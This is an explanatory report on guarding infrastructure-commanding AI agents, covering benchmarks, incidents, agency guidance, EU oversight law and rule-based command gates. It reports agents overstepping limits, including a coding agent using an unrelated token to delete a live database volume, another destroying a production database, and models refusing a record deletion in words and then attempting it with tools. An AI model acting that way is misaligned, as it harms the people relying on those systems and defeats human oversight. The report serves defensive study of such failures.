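# Safety checks on AI agents that issue commands to infrastructure: guarding against hallucination, bias and uncontrolled autonomy

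## How language-model agents come to command infrastructure, and how they fail

A language-model agent is an AI system that carries out a task by repeatedly reading data, choosing and using a tool, and reading the result, until it finishes or runs out of time. Engineers are now connecting such agents to the systems that run cloud services and communication networks, and more tentatively to data centres and power grids. Once one of the tools can change a running system, the agent can issue operational commands, such as restarting a service, rerouting traffic or disconnecting a power line. Automation has issued commands like these for decades, but a conventional script follows steps written beforehand. An agent works out the steps as it goes, so it can deal with faults for which nobody wrote a procedure, but it can also issue commands that nobody expected.

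*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), reports that the first deployments mostly grouped alerts, helped people build queries and analysed incidents afterwards. Later systems plan several steps, call command-line tools and change configurations directly. Some of the pressure to go further comes from AI-written software. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, argues that human review cannot keep pace with the volume of machine-generated code. It also describes Google's work on agents that repair its services autonomously, as part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large online services running. Companies don't need a special product to start using agents on infrastructure. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) points out that the coding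 agents engineers already use can investigate a cluster run by Kubernetes, software that spreads applications over many machines.

People who want to prevent harm from language-model agents that command infrastructure disagree about where to put the safeguard. Some would keep the model as an adviser and leave every command to a person. Others would let the model issue commands but check each one against written rules, simulate its effects first, or allow only commands an operator can undo. Others would rely on the model's own judgment, with more models as reviewers. Knowing where errors arise helps in choosing between these approaches.

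### From alarm to effect

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on test problems, one of which involves a small social network made of microservices, programs that call one another over a network. One of them, the user service, has the wrong network port in its configuration, so other programs cannot reach it. User requests begin to fail, and an alarm goes off.

The agent starts by reading telemetry, the measurements and records that a running system produces: performance metrics, program logs, and traces that follow one request from service to service. It also runs read-only commands through kubectl, the command-line tool for Kubernetes. Clark and colleagues counted about 19 to 28 such reads before an agent made its first change. The model then generates a diagnosis from what the agent has read, for example, that the user service is listening on the wrong port. This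 diagnosis may fit every log line the agent read but be contradicted by others it didn't read.

Next, the agent chooses a tool. It can patch the configuration or restart the service, but a restart would bring the service back with the same wrong port. The agent then fills in the command's parameters (cluster, service, setting and value). An error in this step is easy to miss, since a command with the wrong target is usually valid for some other part of the system. Finally, Kubernetes checks that the caller's credentials permit the change and records the new configuration, and its controllers (programs that keep the running system in line with the recorded configuration) carry it out. Unless somebody has installed further checks, this last step does not compare the command with the fault it is supposed to repair.

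A command may also not have the effect its text specifies. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a web server that kept running out of memory. Its configuration set a limit of 256 mebibytes, but a separate component changed the limit to 16 each time a new copy of the server was created. An agent that read only the configuration would have found nothing wrong with it, and a command to set the limit to 256 would have changed nothing.

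Bilal and colleagues sketch a more guarded version of the same process. When a service slows down after a routine update, the agent looks up recent changes and who owns them, runs a few queries to distinguish between possible explanations, and proposes to withdraw the new feature or shift traffic elsewhere. The proposal must pass a policy check and a check that it breaks no condition the system must always meet. The change then goes to a small share of the system first, called a canary, and is rolled back automatically if things get worse.

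All this concerns software. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and traffic. In OT, too, sensor readings come in and an instruction goes out, through a control system, to a breaker, valve or signal. But a crashed program can usually start again within seconds, while a pump that has run dry or a transformer that has overheated may need replacing. A cloud operator can often try a change on one server in a thousand, which a grid operator can't do because there is only one grid. Yet most measurements of how agents issue commands come from systems where mistakes are comparatively easy to fix. The categories into which Bilal and colleagues sorted their literature cover networks, cloud, IT and security operations, but not OT.

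### How much authority the agents have

Agents differ greatly in how far along this path they may go. Bilal and colleagues describe the differences as a ladder of autonomy, and define each rung by what the agent can reach:

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

Here *k* is the rung, the two *T* terms are the tools that read from the system and the tools that can change it, and *G* stands for the gates, the checks outside the model that a command must pass before it runs. The model does not appear in the formula, so the same model can sit on any rung, depending on its tools and gates.

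Of the 185 works in the survey, only 28 evaluate a language model on an operations task. The other 157 deal with older verification methods, agents in other fields, or standards. Only 13 of the 28 evaluate a working operational system. These 13 systems fall on the ladder as follows.

| Rung | What the agent may do | Systems | Where their developers evaluated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Retrieve and summarise information | 1 | Connected to production |
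| Analyst | Query live data; suggest causes and manual steps | 7 | Five connected to production, one early live prototype, one controlled test |
| Planner | Draft changes; in some cases run them within limits | 5 | One operational case, four controlled tests |
| Closed-loop controller | Make changes continuously and verify the results | 0 | None |

Agents with more authority are less often in real use, and there is less evidence that they are safe. None of the five planners was tested through a full cycle of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback (the return to the state before the command). Bilal and colleagues call this the capability-assurance gap. Their survey covers thirteen systems, too few for percentages, and no second person independently repeated the screening and coding. The survey also acknowledges that companies keep many of their systems private, so controllers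 at the highest level of authority may be in use even though it found no published evidence of any.

*SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes an analyst agent that Microsoft already uses in production to troubleshoot cloud databases. The agent works from a graph of problems, diagnostic steps and causes, with more than 10,000 nodes, which its developers extracted from over 1,300 past incidents. It writes and runs its own queries, but these can only read data, so a wrong suggestion can't break anything unless an engineer acts on it.

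Giving an agent more autonomy can take very little effort. *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (msandbu, 2026) describes the setup of Microsoft's commercial operations agent. The customer fills in a short form, choosing a location, a model provider, a scope, and either "review" or "autonomous" permissions. One setting therefore enables autonomous operation, which the research literature has barely tested. The agent can also have sub-agents, each in its own mode, but all of them share one identity.

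### How often agents get the repair right

SREGym, the benchmark with the misconfigured port, is among the more realistic measurements of what agents do when they can change a system. Each of its 90 problems starts a live Kubernetes cluster with working applications and simulated user traffic, then introduces a real defect, such as a bad configuration, a software bug, a failing disk or an operating-system error. The agent can read metrics, logs and traces and run any kubectl command. It submits a written diagnosis, then repairs the system and reports that it has finished.

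Clark and colleagues grade the diagnosis and the repair separately. For the diagnosis, a language model answers nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent found the right component, described the fault correctly and judged its extent. A pass requires seven of the nine. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdicts matched a human expert's 95% of the time. For the repair, a program checks on the live system whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy. Some runs also include noise, meaning brief disturbances, such as a restarting program or a few lost packets, that are unrelated to the fault and clear up on their own.

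The team tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and a specialised operations agent, Stratus, which it ran with two models. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times, with a limit of 30 minutes. The table shows success rates in per cent, without and with noise.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis | Repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 / 62.6 | 75.6 / 76.3 | 60.7 / 53.7 |
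| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 / 59.3 | 63.7 / 61.9 | 53.3 / 45.9 |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 / 51.5 | 78.5 / 61.1 | 54.8 / 39.6 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 / 38.1 | 40.4 / 41.9 | 27.4 / 26.7 |

Diagnosis succeeds in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs and repair (which the benchmark calls mitigation) in 40.4% to 78.5%. These are averages, and success rates drop steeply on unfamiliar faults. On the 13 problems involving failures that earlier benchmarks lacked, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 28.2% of runs without noise, and Codex did so in 15.4%. One group of these problems reproduces a self-sustaining overload. A hotel-booking application allows only 50 milliseconds for each connection and retries up to 30 times, so a brief shortage of processing power makes every request time out and retry at once, and the flood of retries keeps the system down after the shortage has passed. No agent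 identified both of the conditions that together caused the collapse.

The more interesting result for designing safety checks is that repairs failed in 11% to 32% of cases after a correct diagnosis and succeeded in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. Some agents matched a symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding the cause, and others kept trying until something worked. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.88 when it was right. The extra attempts took a few minutes in a test cluster, but on a live service each would be another operational command based on a wrong diagnosis. The headline figures do not count the harm such attempts might do, so they measure competence more than safety.

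They also date from the first half of 2026, and newer models have appeared since. On a different set of Kubernetes incidents in May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 47% for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 46% for GPT-5.5. These scores are not comparable with SREGym's because the test is a version of ITBench, a dataset that IBM developed, as Hugging Face explains, and it penalises a model for naming causes beyond the true one. Longer investigation did not help much on this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns.

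The SREGym group's most recent result is for a system with no agent. In October 2026, Su and colleagues tested a pipeline in which an ordinary program collects the evidence and a model named Jev only picks answers from lists that the program supplies. The system never writes a command, so it cannot invent one. It passed 80 of 105 diagnoses, or 76.2%, with a median time of 14.6 seconds. The test used 21 faults from a smaller edition of the benchmark, and the pipeline repairs nothing, so the result does not show that it outperforms the agents in the table. For each fault, the outcome was the same on all five attempts, with 16 faults passing and 5 failing. This consistency gives operators a fair chance of learning which faults the system cannot handle.

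### Acting on what is not so

The failed runs stem from two kinds of error. The first, hallucination, is plausible but false content from a model. In an operations agent, the false item may be a reading, a cause, a target or a parameter, and it causes a real fault when the agent issues a command based on it. In one SREGym problem, a disk returns intermittent read errors. Stratus and Claude Code, in three runs each, blamed the application's error-handling code, and neither agent ever proposed checking the disk. This might also be called misdiagnosis, but either way the operator has an agent repairing healthy software while the disk keeps failing.

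Bias here means that an agent systematically favours some causes, actions or affected people over others. Clark and colleagues found that every agent they tested treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault. When that anomaly was noise, some agents later came across evidence of the real cause but dismissed it as unrelated to the problem they had already settled on. Asking one agent to check another is less likely to catch a bias they share than a random mistake, which would vary between agents.

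Such errors can also build up during a task. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) name two patterns in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*. In operational hallucination, the agent keeps issuing actions that fit its own reasoning but not the actual state of the system or the progress of the task. In safety drift, the agent's stated limits gradually weaken until it does what it earlier refused to do.

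Yu and colleagues gave seven models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, with at most ten turns per task. Two of the four tasks were dilemmas, such as moving a patient up a waiting list to save a child. Another was a plainly malicious request to delete a patient's record "just for fun", and the last was a harmless calculation. Four of the models, including GPT-4o, refused the deletion in words and then used their tools on it anyway. In the run the paper describes, the model called the request unethical and illegal, opened the database file several times, and finally tried to run code to remove the record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3 refused and did nothing further.

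One explanation for why an agent refuses a task and later carries it out is that the refusal only adds text to the conversation. It does not end the loop, so on the next turn the model still has the unfinished task and the tools to do it. An agent on a power network could similarly note that a line has to stay in service, then open that line eight steps later.

Yu and colleagues used three or more identical tool calls in a row as the sign of operational hallucination. GPT-4o did this on both dilemmas and on the deletion task, and Llama-3.1 did it even on the harmless calculation. In the run they describe, Llama-3.1 had the right answer within the first few turns but kept rereading the file and recomputing the same average until it ran out of turns.

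This evidence is thin. The study ran one episode per model and task, the models are old, and none of the tasks resembles infrastructure work. The scoring is also crude. On a task the model should refuse, any tool use counts as failure, and opening a file weighs as much as deleting a record. Yu and colleagues call the study a pilot and note that their main score compares what an agent says with what it does over a whole episode, without tracking change over time. The repetition test would need rethinking for operations work, because it would flag an agent that rightly checks three times whether a service has come back up, but miss one that restarts the wrong server once because of an outdated reading. The study's distinction between what an agent writes about its limits and what its tools let it do still holds, and a small company lost money because of that gap in April 2026.

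### Beyond the task: two incidents

Uncontrolled autonomy means that an agent acts beyond its task, its permission or anyone's ability to stop it in time. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives founder Jer Crane's account of how this happened on April 24 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software for safe testing, when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the problem. The volume held the live customer database. The whole incident took nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

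Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the command and explains why it worked. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest of those Railway offers. The request went to an older programming interface that carried out deletions at once, whereas Railway's dashboard delayed them by 48 hours so that users could change their minds. Crane reported that the backups were gone too, but Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data. The company has since extended the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

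Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells the hosting, so both had interests to protect, and the points on which they agree are more useful than either one's conclusions. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent misunderstood what the volume was for. The explicit safety rules that Crane says were in the project's configuration were not enforced when the command ran, because Railway's interface checked only the token. The agent's later "confession" that it had "guessed instead of verifying" got much of the attention, but it deserves little weight, because a model asked to explain itself produces a likely-sounding explanation that may or may not describe what led to the command.

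Crane also stressed that PocketOS had been using the best model on sale. A newer model has since made a very similar mistake. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian-language article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they make it hard to argue that the next model will fix the problem.

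The other incident is much more disputed. In mid-December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, four unnamed people told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, was involved. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the specific allegation that Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions, and that the change did not require a second person's approval, as it normally would have.

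Amazon rejected the story in a public statement, blaming the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and brought no customer inquiries. The Decoder relays a senior AWS employee's account of "at least two production outages". Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false, but in the Financial Times it denied only that a second incident affected any customer-facing AWS service.

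The two accounts of the cause contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Amazon did not say in its statement which command ran or what issued it, and the newspaper's sources do not deny that the permissions were too broad. A role with excessive rights made the deletion possible, and if the sources are right, an agent then chose a drastic remedy that a person might have hesitated over. Amazon is correct that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but the public record is not enough to establish whether one would have. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company afterwards added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

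## The case for keeping the model advisory and a person in charge

The most cautious response to these failures is to let the model read and recommend, but have a person issue every command that could do serious harm. Much current practice already works this way. Eight of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues surveyed can only read data and advise.

Government cyber security agencies are the main advocates of limiting the model to advice and leaving decisions to a person. A false reading or a wrong target in a model's output does no harm until somebody acts on it, and a trained operator has context that the model lacks. The approach works only if operators reject bad suggestions often enough, and there is now some evidence on how often they do.

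### Language models at the edge of the plant

In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Seven other agencies co-wrote it, including the FBI and the cyber security centres of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because models hallucinate and an operator who believes a false answer may damage equipment, halt production or run the plant in unsafe conditions.

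The agencies use "safety" narrowly, to mean whether a dam, a treatment plant or a set of traffic lights can physically hurt people or damage property. Their sentence covers the decision to shut down an overheating boiler, but not every command in the plant. For AI that controls equipment more generally, they use softer language, advising operators to limit active control without a human in the loop.

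The Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial site into layers from the machinery up to the office, can be used to show where AI fits.

| Level | What it contains | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move physical parts | Source of data for training models and noticing deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Lightweight predictive models, for example to detect anomalies or hold a known safe state |
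| 2: local supervision | Control-room software and displays for one process | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems and data archives for the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents, for workflows and analysis |

The table puts language models in its bottom row, in the office network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This describes typical use, and the agencies do not forbid a language model at a lower level of the network. But their advice on network design would make it hard for one to reach the equipment. They prefer that the plant push data out and that the AI system have no standing connection back in, so the model can recommend closing a valve but cannot close it.

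Some AI systems will control equipment directly anyway, and the agencies urge caution with these because problems can escalate before operators notice. They suggest designing the systems so that a person has to step in at certain points, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor gives a conflicting reading. The logs should record the AI under its own identity so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other machines.

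The agencies also want operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's performance may get before the plant stops using it, and to work out how to bypass or replace it. The plant then falls back on manual control or conventional automation. In conventional automation, fixed controllers regulate pressure and temperature many times a second whether or not anyone is reading the model's advice, so keeping the language model advisory doesn't mean that a person has to approve things at that speed.

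An advisory model can still hallucinate. The operator then receives a false reading, often worded as confidently as a true one, and may act on it without checking. The agencies therefore want staff to learn to test AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses. They also want operators to know how many false alarms to expect for each real fault. If one reading in 1,000 reflects a real fault and the model raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy ones, operators will see about ten false alarms for every real fault, and they may well stop checking the alarms.

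### Agents for low-risk tasks only

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from ASD's ACSC, applies the same caution to agents in ordinary IT systems. The Australian centre wrote it with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all before giving it to an agent.

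A task that starts out low-risk may not stay that way. The agencies give the example of an agent whose goal is to maximize a system's uptime. It disables security updates because they require a reboot. In another example, an agent has permission to write anywhere in the file system so that it can install patches. When someone asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it also deletes the logs.

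To prevent this, the agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Their examples are system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They recommend classifying actions by their likely impact and how easily they can be reversed. Moderate-stakes actions would require several agents to agree, and high-stakes actions would also require a person's approval. People should also be able to watch and interrupt a task as it runs, and an agent in an uncertain situation should stop and pass the decision to a person.

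The PocketOS deletion shows why an agent should not decide when to ask for approval. An agent that treats a deletion as the fix for a credentials problem would see no reason to ask. A fixed rule requiring a person to approve every deletion of a storage volume would have applied whatever the agent believed.

A strict reading of the guidance leaves agents very little infrastructure to run. A restart is a kind of system reset, and a configuration change on a live cluster can have a high impact, so a person would have to approve most of the repairs that agents attempted in SREGym. The agencies accept this restriction and want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They also recommend widening an agent's access in stages as experience accumulates, so they don't treat the advisory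 role as permanent. AI has already moved from advising on data-centre cooling to controlling it directly.

ASD's ACSC and its partners concede that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so hallucinations and malicious behaviour may go unnoticed. This weakens the case for human approval, the main safeguard in their guidance, but they still recommend it as one layer among several.

### What European law will require

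Both sets of guidance are voluntary, but in the European Union human oversight will be a legal duty for some infrastructure AI. Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the Act's rule on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar, and to remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

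These duties apply from December 2, 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a law of July 8, postponed them from August 2, 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that is kept up to date. Systems already in use on the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

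The same law narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The new wording, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes such as optimisation, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines add the condition that the rules for infrastructure apply only if the authorities have designated the operator as a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

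The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of examples accompanying the draft guidelines, classifies a system that watches traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk. It does not classify a system that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage as high-risk, because that system takes no action itself and only gives the operator more options. The Commission reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning seems incomplete. A false warning could still lead an operator to switch loads, and an operator who relies on the system may miss an outage it fails to predict. The line is also hard to draw, since the Commission counts as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown.

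Going by the Commission's examples, a company that keeps its model advisory may fall outside Article 14 altogether, even though the article singles out systems that give information or recommendations as the ones where automation bias matters most. The guidelines are still a draft, and the grid examples concern forecasting and detection tools, so it is unclear how the Commission would treat a language model that proposes specific switching commands.

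### How often people catch a bad command

The most useful numbers on human approval come from software engineering. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of the requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure quoted in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

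A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If 3% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 97%. The rise from 93% could mean that users became careless, or that the agent improved and made fewer requests worth refusing. To find out which, someone has to show users a command known to be dangerous and count how many refuse it.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid developers, who did not know which behaviour the study was testing, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. Hyrax, a site for software developers, reports that they caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way.

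People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands after they had answered many requests. Early in a session they blocked about 17%, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%. The fall looks like fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why people who had answered few prompts still let through five out of six dangerous commands. Some may have trusted the agent too much (automation bias), and some may not have understood what the command would do. The published figures don't separate these two causes, which need different remedies, because a rested operator who can't tell that a command is dangerous will still approve it.

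Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It used the study to justify making "auto mode", in which a model screens commands in place of the user, the default for most individual and team plans. That model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Willison accepts that it does better than a person clicking "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still misses 11%. The study's participants also differ from control-room staff. They were paid to take part in a test, and a mistake probably had few consequences for them. A grid operator has specific training, is accountable for mistakes and might check more carefully. Still, operators would need to do several times better than 13.6% before a control room could rely on human approval as its main defence, and they are unlikely to achieve that through good intentions alone.

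Speed is a separate problem. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Steve Tidwell, who directs threat management in the aerospace and defence industry, argues in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* (2026) that a person reviewing an agent at machine speed is only a rubber stamp, who adds delay and gives everyone a false sense of security. His example is a deviation of 0.05 millimetres in a log of 10,000 lines. He would have people audit the limits on an agent's behaviour instead of its individual actions, and call in a human when it does something unusual. The article is an opinion piece without data, and its example is a little unfair, since a competent designer would have a program find the deviation and show it to the reviewer. But his objection does apply to any system whose oversight consists of showing a person the agent's raw output.

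If the number of prompts affects how well people judge them, telling people about automation bias will not do much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the Act's awareness requirement, makes the related criticism that the Act places this duty mainly on AI providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn operators that they may trust the system too readily, but it has less control over how many alarms they handle in a shift or whether anyone blames them for a delay.

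### The operator who has forgotten how

Manual control is a usable fallback only if someone still knows how to run the plant by hand. CISA and ASD's ACSC concede that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it. These staff may also misread its output or lack the expertise to repair the AI.

This is awkward for the advisory approach, because the same people have to judge the model's suggestions and take over when it fails. Engineers who no longer diagnose faults without help will find it harder to spot a wrong diagnosis. As the model improves, they will get less practice, and the remaining errors will be rarer and stranger.

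The agencies expect human involvement to help preserve the skills people need in emergencies. That is plausible if operators work out what to do themselves and compare their answer with the model's, but much less so if they only press "approve", which uses very little of the skill needed for a manual restart. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other instruments, maintaining their operating skills alongside the AI, and writing clear procedures for when it fails. They give no figures on how fast skills decline, so a plant would have to find out for itself, for example by running some shifts without the model and seeing how people cope.

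### Fewer questions, better evidence and a way to stop

Defenders of human approval can reply that these results count against one approval design, and that a better one would ask less often. In SREGym, agents ran many read-only commands before their first change and then made only a few repair attempts. A person who approves only the changes would face a handful of decisions per incident instead of about thirty, although one repair attempt may involve several commands. The number of decisions also depends on the operator's threshold for escalation.

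People seem to treat larger decisions differently. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, against about 3% of individual permission requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve prompts by reflex. That may be right, but users can also reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way. Asking people fewer questions will not be enough on its own. Even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, the developers in Anthropic's study stopped only 17% of the dangerous commands.

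Giving the reviewer better evidence might do more. A person who sees only the agent's summary can judge whether the explanation is coherent, but hallucinated explanations usually are. In the case of the web server that kept running out of memory, an engineer who saw only the agent's proposal and the configuration file would have found nothing odd. A reading taken directly from the running server and shown beside the proposal would have revealed that a much lower limit was in force. In a plant, a second sensor that does not pass through the agent could provide the same kind of check. Anthropic's figures come from ordinary permission prompts, so they do not measure how much better people would do with such a reading.

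Keeping a person in charge can also mean letting them stop an agent, as well as approve its actions. Experienced users of Claude Code already seem to work this way, watching for trouble instead of checking each step. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. For users with at least 750 sessions, the figure is more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study. As users gain experience, the rate at which they interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%. The data don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

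A stop button is only useful if the person has time to press it. It suits a change that spreads gradually through a network, or a repair that takes twenty minutes. It would not have saved the PocketOS volume, because the single command that did the damage had already run by the time anyone noticed. A person has to approve commands like that before they run. Stopping can also do damage in a physical system. If an agent is moving load from one power line to another and someone halts it after the first line has opened but before the second has closed, the customers in between lose their supply. Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state", so engineers have to work out which intermediate states of a sequence like this are safe before the agent starts.

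## The case for checking every command against written rules

A program can check each command against written rules, usually within a tenth of a second, and it does not get tired as human reviewers do. Supporters of this approach treat the model as untrusted, so the agent may propose any command, but a gate outside the model controls whether it runs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) takes this principle furthest. Its design for agents that run Kubernetes clusters requires every safeguard to hold even if an attacker has taken full control of the agent. A gate built to that standard also protects against the agent's own mistakes, because it blocks a forbidden deletion regardless of why the agent proposed it.

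### What the gate takes into account

Bilal and colleagues write the gate as a function:

$$g(a, E, \Pi, \mathcal{I}) \in \{\text{allow},\ \text{deny}\}$$

Here *a* is the proposed command and *E* is the evidence, a record of all the agent's tool calls and their results. Π is the policy, the written rules on what the agent may do, and *I* is the system's invariants, the safety constraints that must always hold. For the user service with the wrong port, *a* would be the patch to the port setting, and *E* would include the reading that revealed the mistake. The policy might let agents change this service but not its database, and an invariant might require at least two copies of the service to keep running.

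Bilal and colleagues propose that when the gate denies a command, the system should reject it, suggest safer alternatives and pass the case to a person along with the evidence. They also point out that even a flawless gate guarantees only the policies and invariants that somebody has modelled. A stale reading or a faulty actuator can still turn an approved command into an accident.

Rules for a gate can concern permission, values, the state of the system or the sequence of commands.

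| Kind of rule | Example | What the gate has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The maintenance agent may restart services but not delete them | Who is asking, for what action, on which target |
| Value | Change a server's power limit by no more than 5% at a time | The command's parameters |
| State | Open a power line only if its parallel line is in service | Current readings from the system |
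| Sequence | No more than three restarts in ten minutes | The record of earlier commands |

Ordinary access control covers only permission. In Kubernetes, it can allow or forbid an agent to scale a service (change the number of running copies), but it can't allow scaling in general while forbidding a scale to zero, which would switch the service off. Podala Narasimha therefore adds a short policy that the cluster's own interface applies to every workload change from an agent's account. The policy refuses deletions, scaling to zero, and any change to the parts of the cluster that hold the control software or the agents themselves. Podala Narasimha reports no measured results for the design, and its value rule would still allow a cut from fifty copies to one. Refusing that cut would require a state rule, because the gate would need data on how many copies the current traffic requires.

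### Refusing by default

A gate also needs a default for commands that no rule mentions. Under default denial, it refuses them, so a forgotten rule causes a false rejection, which engineers notice when the agent can't do its job. If the gate allows them instead, a forgotten rule lets a harmful command through, and engineers discover the omission after the command has done damage.

Failing closed means refusing the command when the check breaks, for example because the gate can't look up the machine. Podala Narasimha's policy does this with a single setting. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes Agent-Lock, a gate for agents that respond to cyber attacks. Agent-Lock treats a machine missing from the inventory as one of the most critical. The drawback is that the gate's data sources may fail in the same outage that the agent is supposed to repair. Podala Narasimha's policy applies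 only to agents' accounts, so engineers can still make changes when the check is broken.

The following rule, for a command that terminates a cloud machine, combines all four kinds of condition and fails closed.

```
RULE terminate_instance (caller, machines)
  if any lookup fails or takes over 2 seconds  -> refuse, alert an engineer
  if caller is not the cleanup agent           -> refuse                     (permission)
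  if the command names more than one machine   -> refuse                     (value)
  if any running service uses the machine      -> refuse, alert an engineer  (state)
  if caller has terminated 3 machines this hour -> refuse, alert an engineer (sequence)
  otherwise                                    -> allow
```

Suppose the cleanup agent asks to terminate test-17, an idle machine left over from last week's tests. The lookups succeed, no running service uses the machine, and the agent has terminated nothing in the past hour, so the gate allows the command.

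A second agent, investigating a slow website, proposes to terminate test-17 before the first command has run. The gate rejects the command because the agent lacks permission. This is arguably a false rejection, since terminating an idle machine would have done no harm. But whoever wrote the rule decided that diagnosis agents should not terminate anything.

The cleanup agent next asks to terminate test-22. It has permission and names only one machine, but the dependency map shows that the billing service reads a database there. The gate refuses the command because of the system's state and alerts an engineer. This command differs from the first only in the machine's number, so checking the text alone could not have revealed the dependency.

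### Triggers, conditions and enforcement

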